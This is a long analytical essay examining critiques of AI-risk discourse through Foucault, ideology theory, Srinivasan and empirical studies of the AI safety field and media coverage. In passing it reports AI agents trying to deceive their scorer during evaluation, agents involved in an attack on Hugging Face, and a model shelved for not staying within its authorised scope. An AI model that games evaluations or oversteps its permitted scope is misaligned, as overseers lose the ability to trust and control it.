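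His other reply, in his 1984 essay *What Is Enlightenment?*, is that studying the accidents that made us what we are can show us how we might stop being that way. This gives genealogy a purpose other than refutation. The category of the delinquent depended on people's choices, so people could choose differently. But a contingent history does not always mean that the thing itself could change. Doctors could easily have discovered bacteria fifty years later, and the bacteria would have been just as infectious.

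Ratcliffe's Oxford thesis on genealogy and power, *Out of the Fly-Bottle* (2025), applies a similar idea to genealogical anxiety, Srinivasan's term for the fear that learning where our beliefs came from will discredit them. Ratcliffe's example is a Christian girl who meets a Hindu classmate and has the thought that Mill had about the churchman. Ratcliffe grants that histories plainly do undermine some beliefs, but argues that the anxiety is "not a philosophical problem at all, but a social one". People live under institutions that seem simply given, so they are shaken to learn that their ways of thinking could have been otherwise. Ratcliffe's remedy is to change the institutions. That might well calm the girl, but she would still want to know whether there is a God.

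### Probabilities, tests and thresholds

A Foucauldian critic of AI risk would study the devices that make it something people can measure and govern. The best known is p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Like a school mark, it puts everyone on one scale, even if they are arguing about different things. An interviewer can ask for it and a senator can quote it. Someone who refuses to give a number because she thinks the evidence does not support one looks evasive, and her view is missing from survey averages.

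A single probability also treats the future as something to predict, although the future depends partly on what people decide. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 0.2 if companies keep racing and at 0.02 if governments slow them down, and thinks the two equally likely. Her p(doom) is 0.11, which leaves out the most useful part of what she believes, that governments could cut the risk tenfold. A critic who points this out has not shown that 0.11 is too high or too low.

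Capability evaluations are almost literally examinations. In the hospitals Foucault described, the examiner gained authority, but the outsiders who examine AI companies often lack it. METR, for example, investigated the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's terms. Foucault also held that people who know they can always be seen are easier to control. But an examination can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure, as when OpenAI's agents tried to deceive their scorer, so a reassuring result is open to doubt.

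Thresholds create categories, much as the prison files did. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then assess the model's dangers and report serious incidents. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations may be just as dangerous, but it falls outside the category unless regulators add it. The category gives officials and auditors a new kind of object to supervise. Researchers can still test how well the amount of training predicts danger, regardless of who chose the threshold.

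Expert testimony raises the issue that Foucault saw in Oppenheimer's case. When Bengio testified to senators about AI in 2023, he used his authority on machine learning to speak about the fate of everybody. A listener may trust him just as much on how institutions would respond to a loss of control, where his training helps much less. That is a good reason to ask which of his statements rest on his expertise, but it isn't a reason to ignore him.

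### What analysts of AI discourse have found

A discourse analyst might show that a claim is false, that some speakers have a privileged position, or that a way of talking excludes alternatives. Recent studies mostly try to show the last.

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares one founding text from each of three camps: people who fear extinction, accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, and critical AI scholars. The first camp's text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and the critics' text comes from Gebru's institute, DAIR. The paper examines how each camp presents AI's future as inevitable and how this affects policy debates. A sense of inevitability discourages people from considering alternatives, but MIRI wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, so it treats catastrophe as inevitable only if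 they don't. The paper describes itself as a snapshot, and one text per camp cannot show how most people in that camp talk.

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, studied 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, following the linguist Norman Fairclough rather than Foucault. He labelled sentences as expressing or resisting excessive trust in technology, then scored each text by the difference between the two sides and by how evenly they were balanced. For example, totals of 40 for and 10 against would give scores of 30 and 25 per cent. He found a wide range of views, which became more polarised after the launch of ChatGPT. He also found that executives commonly admit a risk and then propose more technology as the answer. This excludes other answers, such as not building the system, but it does not show that the risk is imaginary, since a company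 can profit from offering a solution to a real danger.

Neither study measures how much power its speakers have. Both examine authors who were already prominent, and Pérez-Urbina explicitly declines to make claims about effects on society. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction made technology executives so prominent in policy debates, since the executives already had power and resources.

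*AI Literacy* (2026) is openly Foucauldian, but its subject is teaching people to use language models, not AI risk. It argues that all systems of knowledge are selective and that "selectivity is always a form of power". Language models, for instance, favour published sources over oral traditions. If that is right, it applies equally to MIRI, DAIR and the paper itself, so it can't count against any one of them in particular. A critic has to say what a particular account left out and whether including it would change the conclusion.

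*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), which combines large-scale text analysis with interviews, reports two relevant earlier studies. Johnson and Verdicchio warn that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with the autonomy of the people whose choices cause the harm. If a forecaster has made that mistake, correcting it could change her forecast. Fast and Horvitz examined 30 years of AI coverage in the *New York Times* and found growing concern about losing control alongside hopes for benefits such as better healthcare.

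Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, comes closest to arguing that a forecast is wrong. He is not a Foucauldian, and he criticises two scenarios from 2025 in which people gradually lose control of society without a sudden takeover. He objects that in both, feedback between institutions only makes things worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real people, he argues, would notice what was happening, interpret it and organise. This objection counts against one route to Carlsmith's fifth premise, regardless of who wrote the scenarios or why. But Jedlička is not reassured, because he thinks the worst disruption may come from conflict over the expected arrival of powerful AI. He compares such expectations to a rumour that a bank will fail, which can ruin a sound bank. He uses historical analogies and does not estimate how often opposition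 succeeds, so a reader can lower her credence in an unopposed slide but has little basis for saying by how much.

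## Ideology critique: whom the talk of AI risk serves

In *Truth and Power*, Foucault also said that he found the notion of ideology hard to use, because people always set it against something that counts as the truth. Marxists and the critical theorists who came after them keep that contrast, calling a body of belief an ideology when it is defective and helps to sustain domination. In the autumn of 2026, several critics made this argument about the fear of AI. Staff and executives of the AI companies were giving some of the loudest warnings, and the critics asked what the companies had to gain.

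Eagleton (1994) explains in the anthology *Ideology* that the French aristocrat Antoine Destutt de Tracy coined the word "ideology" for a new science of ideas. Napoleon, who came to blame Tracy's circle even for his defeat in Russia, helped turn the word into an insult.

### Three grounds for criticism

The anthology reprints a chapter of *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), in which the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguishes three grounds for calling beliefs ideological. Suppose the officials who run a town believe that one group of residents is lazy.

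- Epistemic: the belief is false, has poor support, or is not the kind of belief its holders take it for. In Geuss's example, people treat the members of a group as lazy until they become lazy. The officials go wrong if they then justify the treatment by citing the laziness as a plain fact.
- Functional: the belief helps to support an unjust arrangement, such as lower wages for the group.
- Genetic: the officials hold the belief from a motive they could not admit, such as saving the town money.

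Geuss recognizes that criticizing a belief for its origin looks like the genetic fallacy. He replies that such criticism works only if a hidden motive is the only support for the belief, so that people who admitted the motive would see that they had no reason left to hold it.

Geuss also distinguishes beliefs that justify an unjust order from beliefs that merely keep it stable. People who think their rulers are strong and ruthless may not rebel, but nobody could use that thought to justify the rulers, and it may well be true. The philosopher Tommie Shelby therefore argued in a 2003 paper on racism that a belief's role in supporting oppression is only "part of what makes" it ideological (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology*, 2025). On his account, the belief must also be distorted or badly founded. Prisoners may stay in a camp because they correctly believe that the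 guards will shoot anyone who climbs the fence, but there is nothing wrong with their thinking.

So a critic who follows Shelby cannot show that the fear of AI is ideological just by showing that companies profit from it. She also has to find a fault in the forecasts.

### Marx, the Frankfurt School and Habermas

Marx and Engels wrote in 1846 that "the thoughts of the dominant class are in every epoch the dominant thoughts". They argued that the owners of the means of producing goods also control the means of producing ideas. A mill owner could buy a newspaper and his workers could not, so the workers mostly read what owners believed. This claim covers both the function of the ideas and their origin, since they suit the owners and spread because the owners pay for them. It doesn't explain why the workers believed what they read. Buchanan and Levinson note in *Theories of Ideology* (2025)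 that Marx never made clear how ideology makes workers compliant.

Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, leading members of the Frankfurt School of critical theory, wrote about films, radio and magazines in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947). They claim that advertising has triumphed when consumers feel compelled to buy products even though they see through them. A listener may know that a jingle is nonsense and still buy the soap. If Horkheimer and Adorno are right, a message can serve the seller without anybody believing it, and exposing it as false will not stop it from working.

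Habermas, from the School's next generation, argued in his 1968 essay *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* that governments had come to justify themselves by technical progress and economic growth. Questions about how people want to live then look like technical problems for experts to solve without asking the public. In Geuss's terms, the fault is epistemic, because people mistake one kind of question for another.

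The talk of AI risk is open to Habermas's complaint. An engineer may know better than anyone how an AI system behaves, but that doesn't qualify him to decide how much danger everybody else should accept. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects that journalists treat the people who build AI as the ones who know best, and either ignore critics from outside the industry or label them sceptics. Even if a company's estimate of a 10 per cent risk were exactly right, someone would still have to decide whether the company may impose it.

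### When a benefit explains a belief

The theory of ideology grew out of the question of why the many obey the few. Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, quotes the English radical William Benbow, who wrote in 1832 that the people submitted because they did not know their own worth and power, and that the ruling classes encouraged this ignorance. His explanation assumes that people come to hold the beliefs their rulers need them to hold.

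Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, attacks that assumption in an essay that Eagleton also reprints. He argues that a belief's serving a group's interests is no reason to think those interests explain it. Umbrella sellers gain when people expect rain, but they do not write the weather forecast. Beliefs that grow out of an interest also do not necessarily serve it. A man who convinces himself that he is about to be promoted may become so smug that he is not promoted.

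Explaining a belief by its benefits requires a feedback mechanism through which the benefits sustain the belief. Elster's example is the competition between the French and Italian schools of criminology, both of which he regards as scientifically worthless. The Italian school lost because it was too deterministic for the judges and prison experts whose co-operation it needed, since people who punish offenders want to think that offenders have some free will. In *On Voluntary Servitude* (1996), Michael Rosen argued against the whole tradition that nobody had shown how unjust societies produce the illusions that are supposed to preserve them. People may obey simply because each is afraid to rebel alone.

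G. A. Cohen defended explanations by function in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). Naturalists who knew nothing of natural selection could reasonably think that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. In Cohen's view, such an explanation needs a "consequence law", a regularity in which a thing tends to appear wherever it would have a certain effect. To explain an ideology this way, a critic would have to show that beliefs tend to spread when they would help a ruling class keep power, and that comparable beliefs without that effect do not.

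Elster replied that the pattern might have a common cause. Prosperity, for instance, could make rulers secure and also make a flattering belief popular. Cohen thought that comparisons and experiments could rule this out. Elster doubted that anyone could do so in practice without knowing the mechanism, and suggested that perhaps no explanation in history had met Cohen's standard. Cohen is right that we can know that something has a function before we know how it came to have it, but his standard requires comparing many cases, and there is only one AI industry.

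Comparisons with other industries do little to support the critics. Tobacco companies denied for decades that their product killed people, and airlines do not sell tickets by warning of crashes. If AI companies advertise by frightening people, they are unusual, and the critics have to explain why.

### The charge that doom sells

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) offers an explanation. It borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Put together from several critics, the argument runs as follows:

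1. Anyone who says that a product could wipe out humanity implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful.
2. Investors and customers pay for power.
3. Officials who believe that only the makers understand so dangerous a thing will let the makers write the rules.
4. The warnings exist, or get so much attention, because of these benefits.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, covers the first two steps with a joke: if AI can end civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails". He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* supplies the third step, claiming that the unspoken message of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was that governments should stay out of the way. The letter is a poor example, because it called for governments to impose a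 moratorium if the companies would not pause.

The critics mostly do not accuse anyone of lying. Jacobin accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and Serazio says the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". If the speakers are sincere, the fourth step needs a mechanism. A company might let staff say alarming things that impress investors but silence those whose warnings put customers off. Jacobin hints at this when it calls Hubinger's statement officially sanctioned. Investors might also prefer founders who think AI will change everything, or people might enjoy believing that their job is the most important in the world.

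Each of these mechanisms would make insiders' warnings weaker evidence. They would much less seriously weaken the testimony of Hinton, who left Google to speak more freely, and would not weaken the evidence from the agents' messages that METR read.

Jacobin also attacks the forecast itself, as Shelby's account requires. It argues that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat, so it cannot develop further goals such as self-preservation. But a thermostat heats the house whether or not it has goals, and Hugging Face had the same problem whether or not we call what directed OpenAI's agents a goal.

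### Checking the charge against events

If the warnings were mainly advertising, we would expect companies to prosper while giving them and to avoid any expensive follow-up. If the warnings were also a shield, we would expect governments to treat the companies leniently.

OpenAI's growth is consistent with the claim that talk of AI risk serves the companies that give the warnings. Its annualised revenue rose from over $20 billion in 2025 to over $40 billion by August 2026, according to *The Business Times*. On 29 September 2026, a day after news that OpenAI had shelved a model over safety, Reuters reported that the company was seeking $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Fear clearly had not driven investors away, but it is much less clear that fear had attracted them, since customers may have been buying tools that worked. Nvidia, whose head calls for calm, also roughly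 doubled its revenue over the year to July, though the comparison is imperfect because it sells chips to the companies that give the warnings.

The White House accord also fits this critique. On 29 September, six technology companies agreed to police themselves, in an agreement that Trump described as "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). If the warnings are a shield, the companies should want light rules like these. But Trump had called the warnings a "HOAX" earlier that month, so he is very unlikely to have agreed to light rules out of awe at the danger.

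Other officials took the warnings badly. 24sata's *Zašto nam tech divovi govore da će nas AI sve pobiti?*, a Croatian report on a *Guardian* analysis, quotes David Sacks, one of Trump's technology advisers, as saying that demanding a preferred set of rules in this way would look like blackmail. The report also lists ways in which even a slowdown could benefit Anthropic, by making it look responsible before its share sale, heading off stricter laws and holding back Chinese rivals. As Elster might have predicted, people are less easily persuaded by a message that so obviously suits the person delivering it.

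The federal investigation weakens the idea that talk of AI risk shields AI companies from scrutiny. On 30 September, a day after the accord, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The investigation concerns unfair or deceptive acts and could end in civil penalties, though the commission has not said whether it has found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the commission opened the investigation in the summer, so it is weak evidence about September's warnings, but it does show that years of doom talk had not kept the investigators away.

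NonZero reported that OpenAI's president helps fund the super PAC behind a lobbying group that attacks safety advocates. If fear of AI were the company's best advertising, he would be paying to discredit that advertising.

Resignations also weaken the charge, because a company cannot approve what people say after they leave. The reach of their warnings does not follow the companies' need to sell, either. Fortune reported that Mrinank Sharma's warning when he left Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million views in two days, and that Coxon's in September drew more than 100 million within days.

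In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a California law, SB 53, that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2024 OpenAI had opposed a tougher California bill, SB 1047, that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophes. Either position could come from a company that wants mild rules in order to prevent harsh ones, or from a company that wants sensible rules. It is harder for the critics to explain why Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the benefits of SB 1047, once amended, probably outweighed its costs.

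OpenAI's pauses are also ambiguous. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks. The Associated Press reported that in late September the company paused training its latest models until it had better safeguards. A two-week pause costs little and makes headlines about how powerful the models are, but an open-ended pause is expensive for a company that is trying to raise money, so the longer it lasts, the less it looks like publicity.

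The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra counts for more. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had delayed its newest model over safety concerns. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks three explanations of OpenAI's warnings equally likely: the company is advertising, it is worried about lawsuits over misbehaving products, or it is worried about catastrophe. She gives an advertiser a 0.05 chance of shelving a flagship model for misbehaviour, and each kind of worried company a 0.2 chance. After the shelving, her credence in advertising should fall from 0.33 to 0.11, and her credence in each of the other two should rise to 0.44. She has good reason to think that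 OpenAI found a real fault, but she cannot yet tell whether it is worried about lawsuits or catastrophe.

Critics could explain away all of these facts. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, asks why the companies refuse to shut their systems down if extinction is imminent, and treats the refusal as a reason to doubt the warnings. A critic who also reads each pause as a publicity stunt leaves the companies no way to show that they mean their warnings. Like Newport, such a critic needs to say in advance what would change her mind, such as company support for a law letting outsiders stop a training run.

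### The charge that doom distracts

Critics also say that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms that benefit the companies. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, argues that the press's obsession distracts from a deadlier problem, that the regulators who should protect the public no longer function. The Indian Express points to ownership and to the use of AI in medicine, policing and the courts, where systems repeat past patterns. A May 2026 article in CounterPunch mentions displaced workers and police surveillance. It also cites a Brookings report that US federal commitments to AI contracts had risen by 966 per cent since 2024, to $7.2 billion, nearly all from the Pentagon.

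These matters deserve attention whether or not the companies planned the distraction. But the charge succeeds only if attention to extinction reduces attention to these matters, and experiments on individual readers have found little sign that it does. The FTC opened an investigation into harms to consumers while the argument about extinction was going on.

The critics also disagree about which belief is the distraction. CounterPunch criticizes accelerationism, the view that people can't stop superintelligent AI and should hurry it along, as the ideology of a state-backed oligopoly. Prospect argues that boosters and doomers both serve the industry by proclaiming the technology's awesome power. Companies could also use the opposite view, that AI is weak and harmless, to argue that it needs no special rules. If a company can profit from the beliefs that AI will save us, that it will kill us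 and that it can do neither, its profits don't help us choose between them.

### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

Jacobin notes that people who fear AI justify building it by saying that less careful people will otherwise build it first. This belief is a much better target for ideology critique than the forecast of extinction. According to Jacobin, it was part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to Google's DeepMind.

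The companies can use this belief to answer Wallens's question. Suppose a founder puts the risk of extinction at 0.12 if she leaves the field to her rivals and 0.10 if she competes with them carefully. She can sincerely think that AI may kill everyone and still work on it, so her continuing to build it does not show that she is pretending.

Her belief is open to criticism on all three of Geuss's grounds. It justifies her company's power and her own wealth. The New Republic describes the central premise of longtermist effective altruism as close to a "moral permission structure" that excuses opulence. It says that Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in an accounting fraud, admitted that his altruism had been a cover for pursuing wealth and power. It adds that this isn't true of everyone in the movement.

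The belief is also partly self-fulfilling. If every founder joins the race because she expects the others to, there will be a race. Each founder can then cite it as a fact she had no part in creating, just as the officials cited the laziness they had caused.

Finally, the whole justification depends on the gap between 0.12 and 0.10. Nobody can check those figures, and a founder who reversed them would have to give up a fortune. A hidden motive could easily produce a gap that small.

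None of this rules out that her rivals are worse. She could ask forecasters who own no shares in any AI company to estimate both figures, and check whether the gap remains. If it disappears, the AI extinction argument is no weaker, because Carlsmith's premise about incentives does not require the companies' reasons to be good.

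## Origins as a critique of which questions get asked

A critic can object to the question a forecast answers without disputing the forecast. In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball says that the real counter-argument to warnings from the AI industry is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". His best example is AGI, which people in the industry usually define as the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as an average person. If somebody asks them about empathy, though, they tend to say that it doesn't count. That leaves only abilities that engineers can measure and companies can sell, and anyone who asks when AGI will arrive has already accepted that restriction.

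Ball's critique does touch on how likely the danger is. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and policy at University College London, warning against basing regulations on "a future fantasy", and whether the danger is a fantasy depends on its probability. The objection to the framing doesn't depend on that probability. History is better suited to supporting this objection than to debunking, because people often choose their questions for reasons that have little to do with the answers.

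### Srinivasan's alternative to debunking

Srinivasan's 2019 essay *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* defends a general version of this view. She begins with the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who said that if horses could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses. He meant that the Greeks believed in human-like gods only because they were human themselves. Srinivasan doubts that anyone can explain why a cause unrelated to a belief's truth should count against the belief, though many people feel that it should.

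Srinivasan thinks the critic's best hope is the safety test, which a belief fails if the person's method could easily have led to a false one. Suppose a critic says that she is a feminist only because of a left-wing education, and that accepting whatever one is taught is an unsafe method. She would answer that her method is instead to reflect on women's experiences with the help of feminist theory, and that people with patriarchal views use a worse one. The critic will object that she can call their method worse only by assuming that feminism is true. But he also has to say which method she used. Srinivasan argues that nobody can do this without already having a view about whether her beliefs amount to knowledge, so the critic is assuming what he set out to prove.

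He still has some power over her, because she now has to think, as Dworkin did, that she was lucky in her upbringing. This is easy to accept in some cases. The theologian William Paley, who believed that nature showed signs of a designer, died four years before Darwin was born and would probably have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. But a Christian has little reason to expect that more evidence would persuade a Hindu. Srinivasan notes that powerful people have used a belief in their own luck to justify ruling everyone else, but she is less troubled by a worker who thinks his job lets him see exploitation his employer misses.

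Her doubts about debunking are most convincing in ethics. If a forum's members kept making wrong predictions about AI, their method would be unreliable by anyone's standards.

Srinivasan proposes asking instead what effects our ideas have and whose power they support. She reads Nietzsche as a critic who cared less about whether modern morality is true than about how it holds exceptional people back. Her main modern example is the historian Samuel Moyn, who traces the rise of human rights talk to the 1970s. Moyn suggests that this talk helped justify Western interventions and, by focusing only on whether people have enough, allowed inequality to grow. The philosopher John Tasioulas objects that this confuses a moral demand with people's imperfect attempts to meet it, and that one might as well complain that love has not done enough. Srinivasan replies that Moyn is explaining why human rights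 talk succeeded, which is that it let powerful states stay dominant while appearing to serve justice.

That reply needs a mechanism, as Elster said of the Marxists, and Srinivasan admits in a footnote that it is complex to say what selects ideas that nobody introduced for their effects. Part of Moyn's complaint holds even without a mechanism, because people who ask only whether everyone has enough will not notice how far the rich have pulled ahead, even if nobody planned the omission or gained from it.

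Srinivasan also thinks that people can change the world by changing how they describe it, which she calls worldmaking. If people say "sex worker" instead of "prostitute", it becomes odd to ask whether a woman would do this without pay, and natural to ask whether she has labour rights. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued that the law on rape reflected men's experience, so it focused on violent strangers, although women are most often raped by men they know. Under the old concept, the most common cases could go unheard even if courts decided all the others correctly.

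### Pursuing a theory without accepting it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. He thought that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems so far, but may reasonably pursue a younger one that is making faster progress. Chemists in the early nineteenth century, for example, had good reason to work on John Dalton's atomic theory before they had good reason to accept it. Koertge's *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* reports that Laudan considered the development of science more or less rational, a view that would be hard to defend if nobody could work on a theory until it had beaten its rivals.

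Someone who has a credence of only 0.02 in the AI extinction argument may still sensibly want people to study it, as a school holds fire drills without expecting a fire, while someone with a credence of 0.5 may oppose a particular line of research because she thinks it will make matters worse.

Donors, friends and fashion can determine which questions people study without making their results wrong. But calling a problem the most important one means comparing it with others. Suppose a group has studied one danger for twenty years and ranks it above nine others that it has never studied. Its estimate of that danger may be excellent, but it has very little evidence for the ranking. A history of how the group chose its subject can therefore cast doubt on its priorities without casting doubt on its forecast.

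### Whether a term keeps its founder's meaning

*AI Safety, Explained* (Torres 2026) argues that the vocabulary of AI safety contains a hidden aim. On Torres's account, Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for any event that would prevent a cosmic utopia full of digital posthumans, and the alignment problem is how to ensure that a superintelligent AI does not cause such an event. Torres concludes that an "aligned" AI is one that brings the utopia about, and that the aims of AI safety, "as traditionally conceived", broadly favour human extinction, because posthumans would take our place.

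Bostrom's own definition was wider, covering any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Torres's paraphrase fits the second half much better than the first. But the wording does support Torres on one point. Machines that people build are arguably a form of intelligent life originating on Earth, so if they painlessly replaced us and flourished, Bostrom's definition might not count this as a catastrophe, which would surprise most people who hear the phrase "existential risk".

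Torres's step from there to alignment does not work, because an AI system can avoid preventing a utopia without bringing one about. A system that finds a cure for malaria and then does nothing more has caused no existential catastrophe, but it has not taken anyone to the stars.

The meanings of words also change. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", yet physicists split atoms without contradicting themselves. Swoboda and colleagues found that both critics and believers use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk loosely, but that the discussion is now mostly about human extinction. They propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) aims to examine how AI could lead to human extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, refers to AI "fully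 aligned with human goals and values". If happy machines replaced everybody, the outcome would be a disaster by the first paper's standard, and the machines would be misaligned by the second's unless people had wanted to be replaced.

The older aim still has supporters. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. This supports Torres's view that some people building AI want a posthuman future. But Hendrycks is a prominent AI safety researcher who regards that wish as a danger, so it can hardly be what "safety" means to him.

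Torres's history does raise the useful question of whose goals an aligned system would serve. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Shapira interviews Stephen Casper, an AI governance researcher who is relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence. Casper fears that a handful of companies will control extremely powerful AI, and wants to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with "their creators' goals". His worry has nothing to do with posthumans, but it is easy to miss if people define alignment without saying whose goals the system should serve.

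### Who sets the agenda

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the people who work on AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with its own ways of producing knowledge. The ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety itself brought them together. The paper examines how the community develops and spreads its ideas through career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

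Each of these can affect which questions people ask. Whoever offers a prize chooses the question before anyone enters. A career adviser who thinks one problem is the most pressing will send more young people to work on it, and their numbers may then make it look more pressing. Forecasters prefer questions that somebody can settle by a certain date. Cancer researchers also have prizes and mentors, so none of this is unique to AI safety. The paper deliberately does not examine parallel communities in depth, so it is better evidence of how the AI safety agenda formed than of whether that agenda is narrower than others. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, AI safety researchers left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths.

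In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro measured what the field publishes by using a language model to sort 69,290 papers by type, based on their titles and abstracts. The papers came from ten leading conferences held between 2020 and 2025. The table gives the number of papers of each type and their share of all accepted papers.

| Type of paper | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
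| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers that focus on race | 17 (0.2%) | 69 (0.3%) |

Safety overtook ethics, though ethics also grew slightly faster than the conferences did. Of the 2,182 safety papers from all six years, 8 mention race and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm counts as "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is.

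The figures do not establish this. Silva and Oduro told the model to file most work on social bias under ethics, and they acknowledge that this instruction produces part of the result. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers, so safety researchers may simply be writing about models and not about people. Silva and Oduro have better evidence in a few studies of toxic-language filters and alignment training, which found that these techniques harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Safety's own methods caused the harm, yet the researchers framed and published the studies as ethics. As in MacKinnon's point about rape, a definition determines which injuries count.

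In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simpler definition that counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems as safety research. This would include the studies of toxicity filters, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that the definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their work.

The boundary matters most when it determines which risks trigger action. Silva and Oduro report that the leading AI developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but that most set none for racial discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions.

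Silva and Oduro's findings also fit poorly with the criticism that extinction dominates research. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers are mainly about controlling AI systems, their scheming, their dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Nearly three quarters concern interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attacking models to find their weaknesses, or training them to behave. Some of these researchers may have chosen their subjects because they fear extinction, but much of what they learn is useful to people who don't.

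### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

The Distraction Argument requires that talk of extinction take attention or money from something else, so a narrow agenda is not enough to support it. Swoboda and colleagues compared its premises with events. Investment in generative AI nearly octupled in a year to reach $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024, and the company took the feature offline. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs may exist, since cleaning bias out of training data may do little to prevent extinction.

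They chose these examples themselves, and one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so readers have reason to check whether the selection is fair. Lazar and Nelson give an example on the other side in *AI safety on whose terms?*, noting that major companies were said to be investing heavily in AI safety while cutting "trust and safety" work. But a company that wanted to save money might have made the same cuts even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

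An experiment can make that comparison, at least for the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online studies in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines and opening passages about AI threatening humanity's existence, a second read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was and how much impact it would have.

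As intended, the alarming headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows their effect on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. The adjusted p-value allows for the large number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

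| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one row, the 0.42 drop in how much impact people thought present harms would have, suggests distraction. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one from each category. Every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

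The experiments are good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make readers care less about bias or lost jobs, but poor evidence about how a legislature divides its attention. A reader can rate two dangers as high without choosing between them, but a committee with one free afternoon has to choose which hearing to hold. The effect of a few headlines in one sitting may also differ from that of years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

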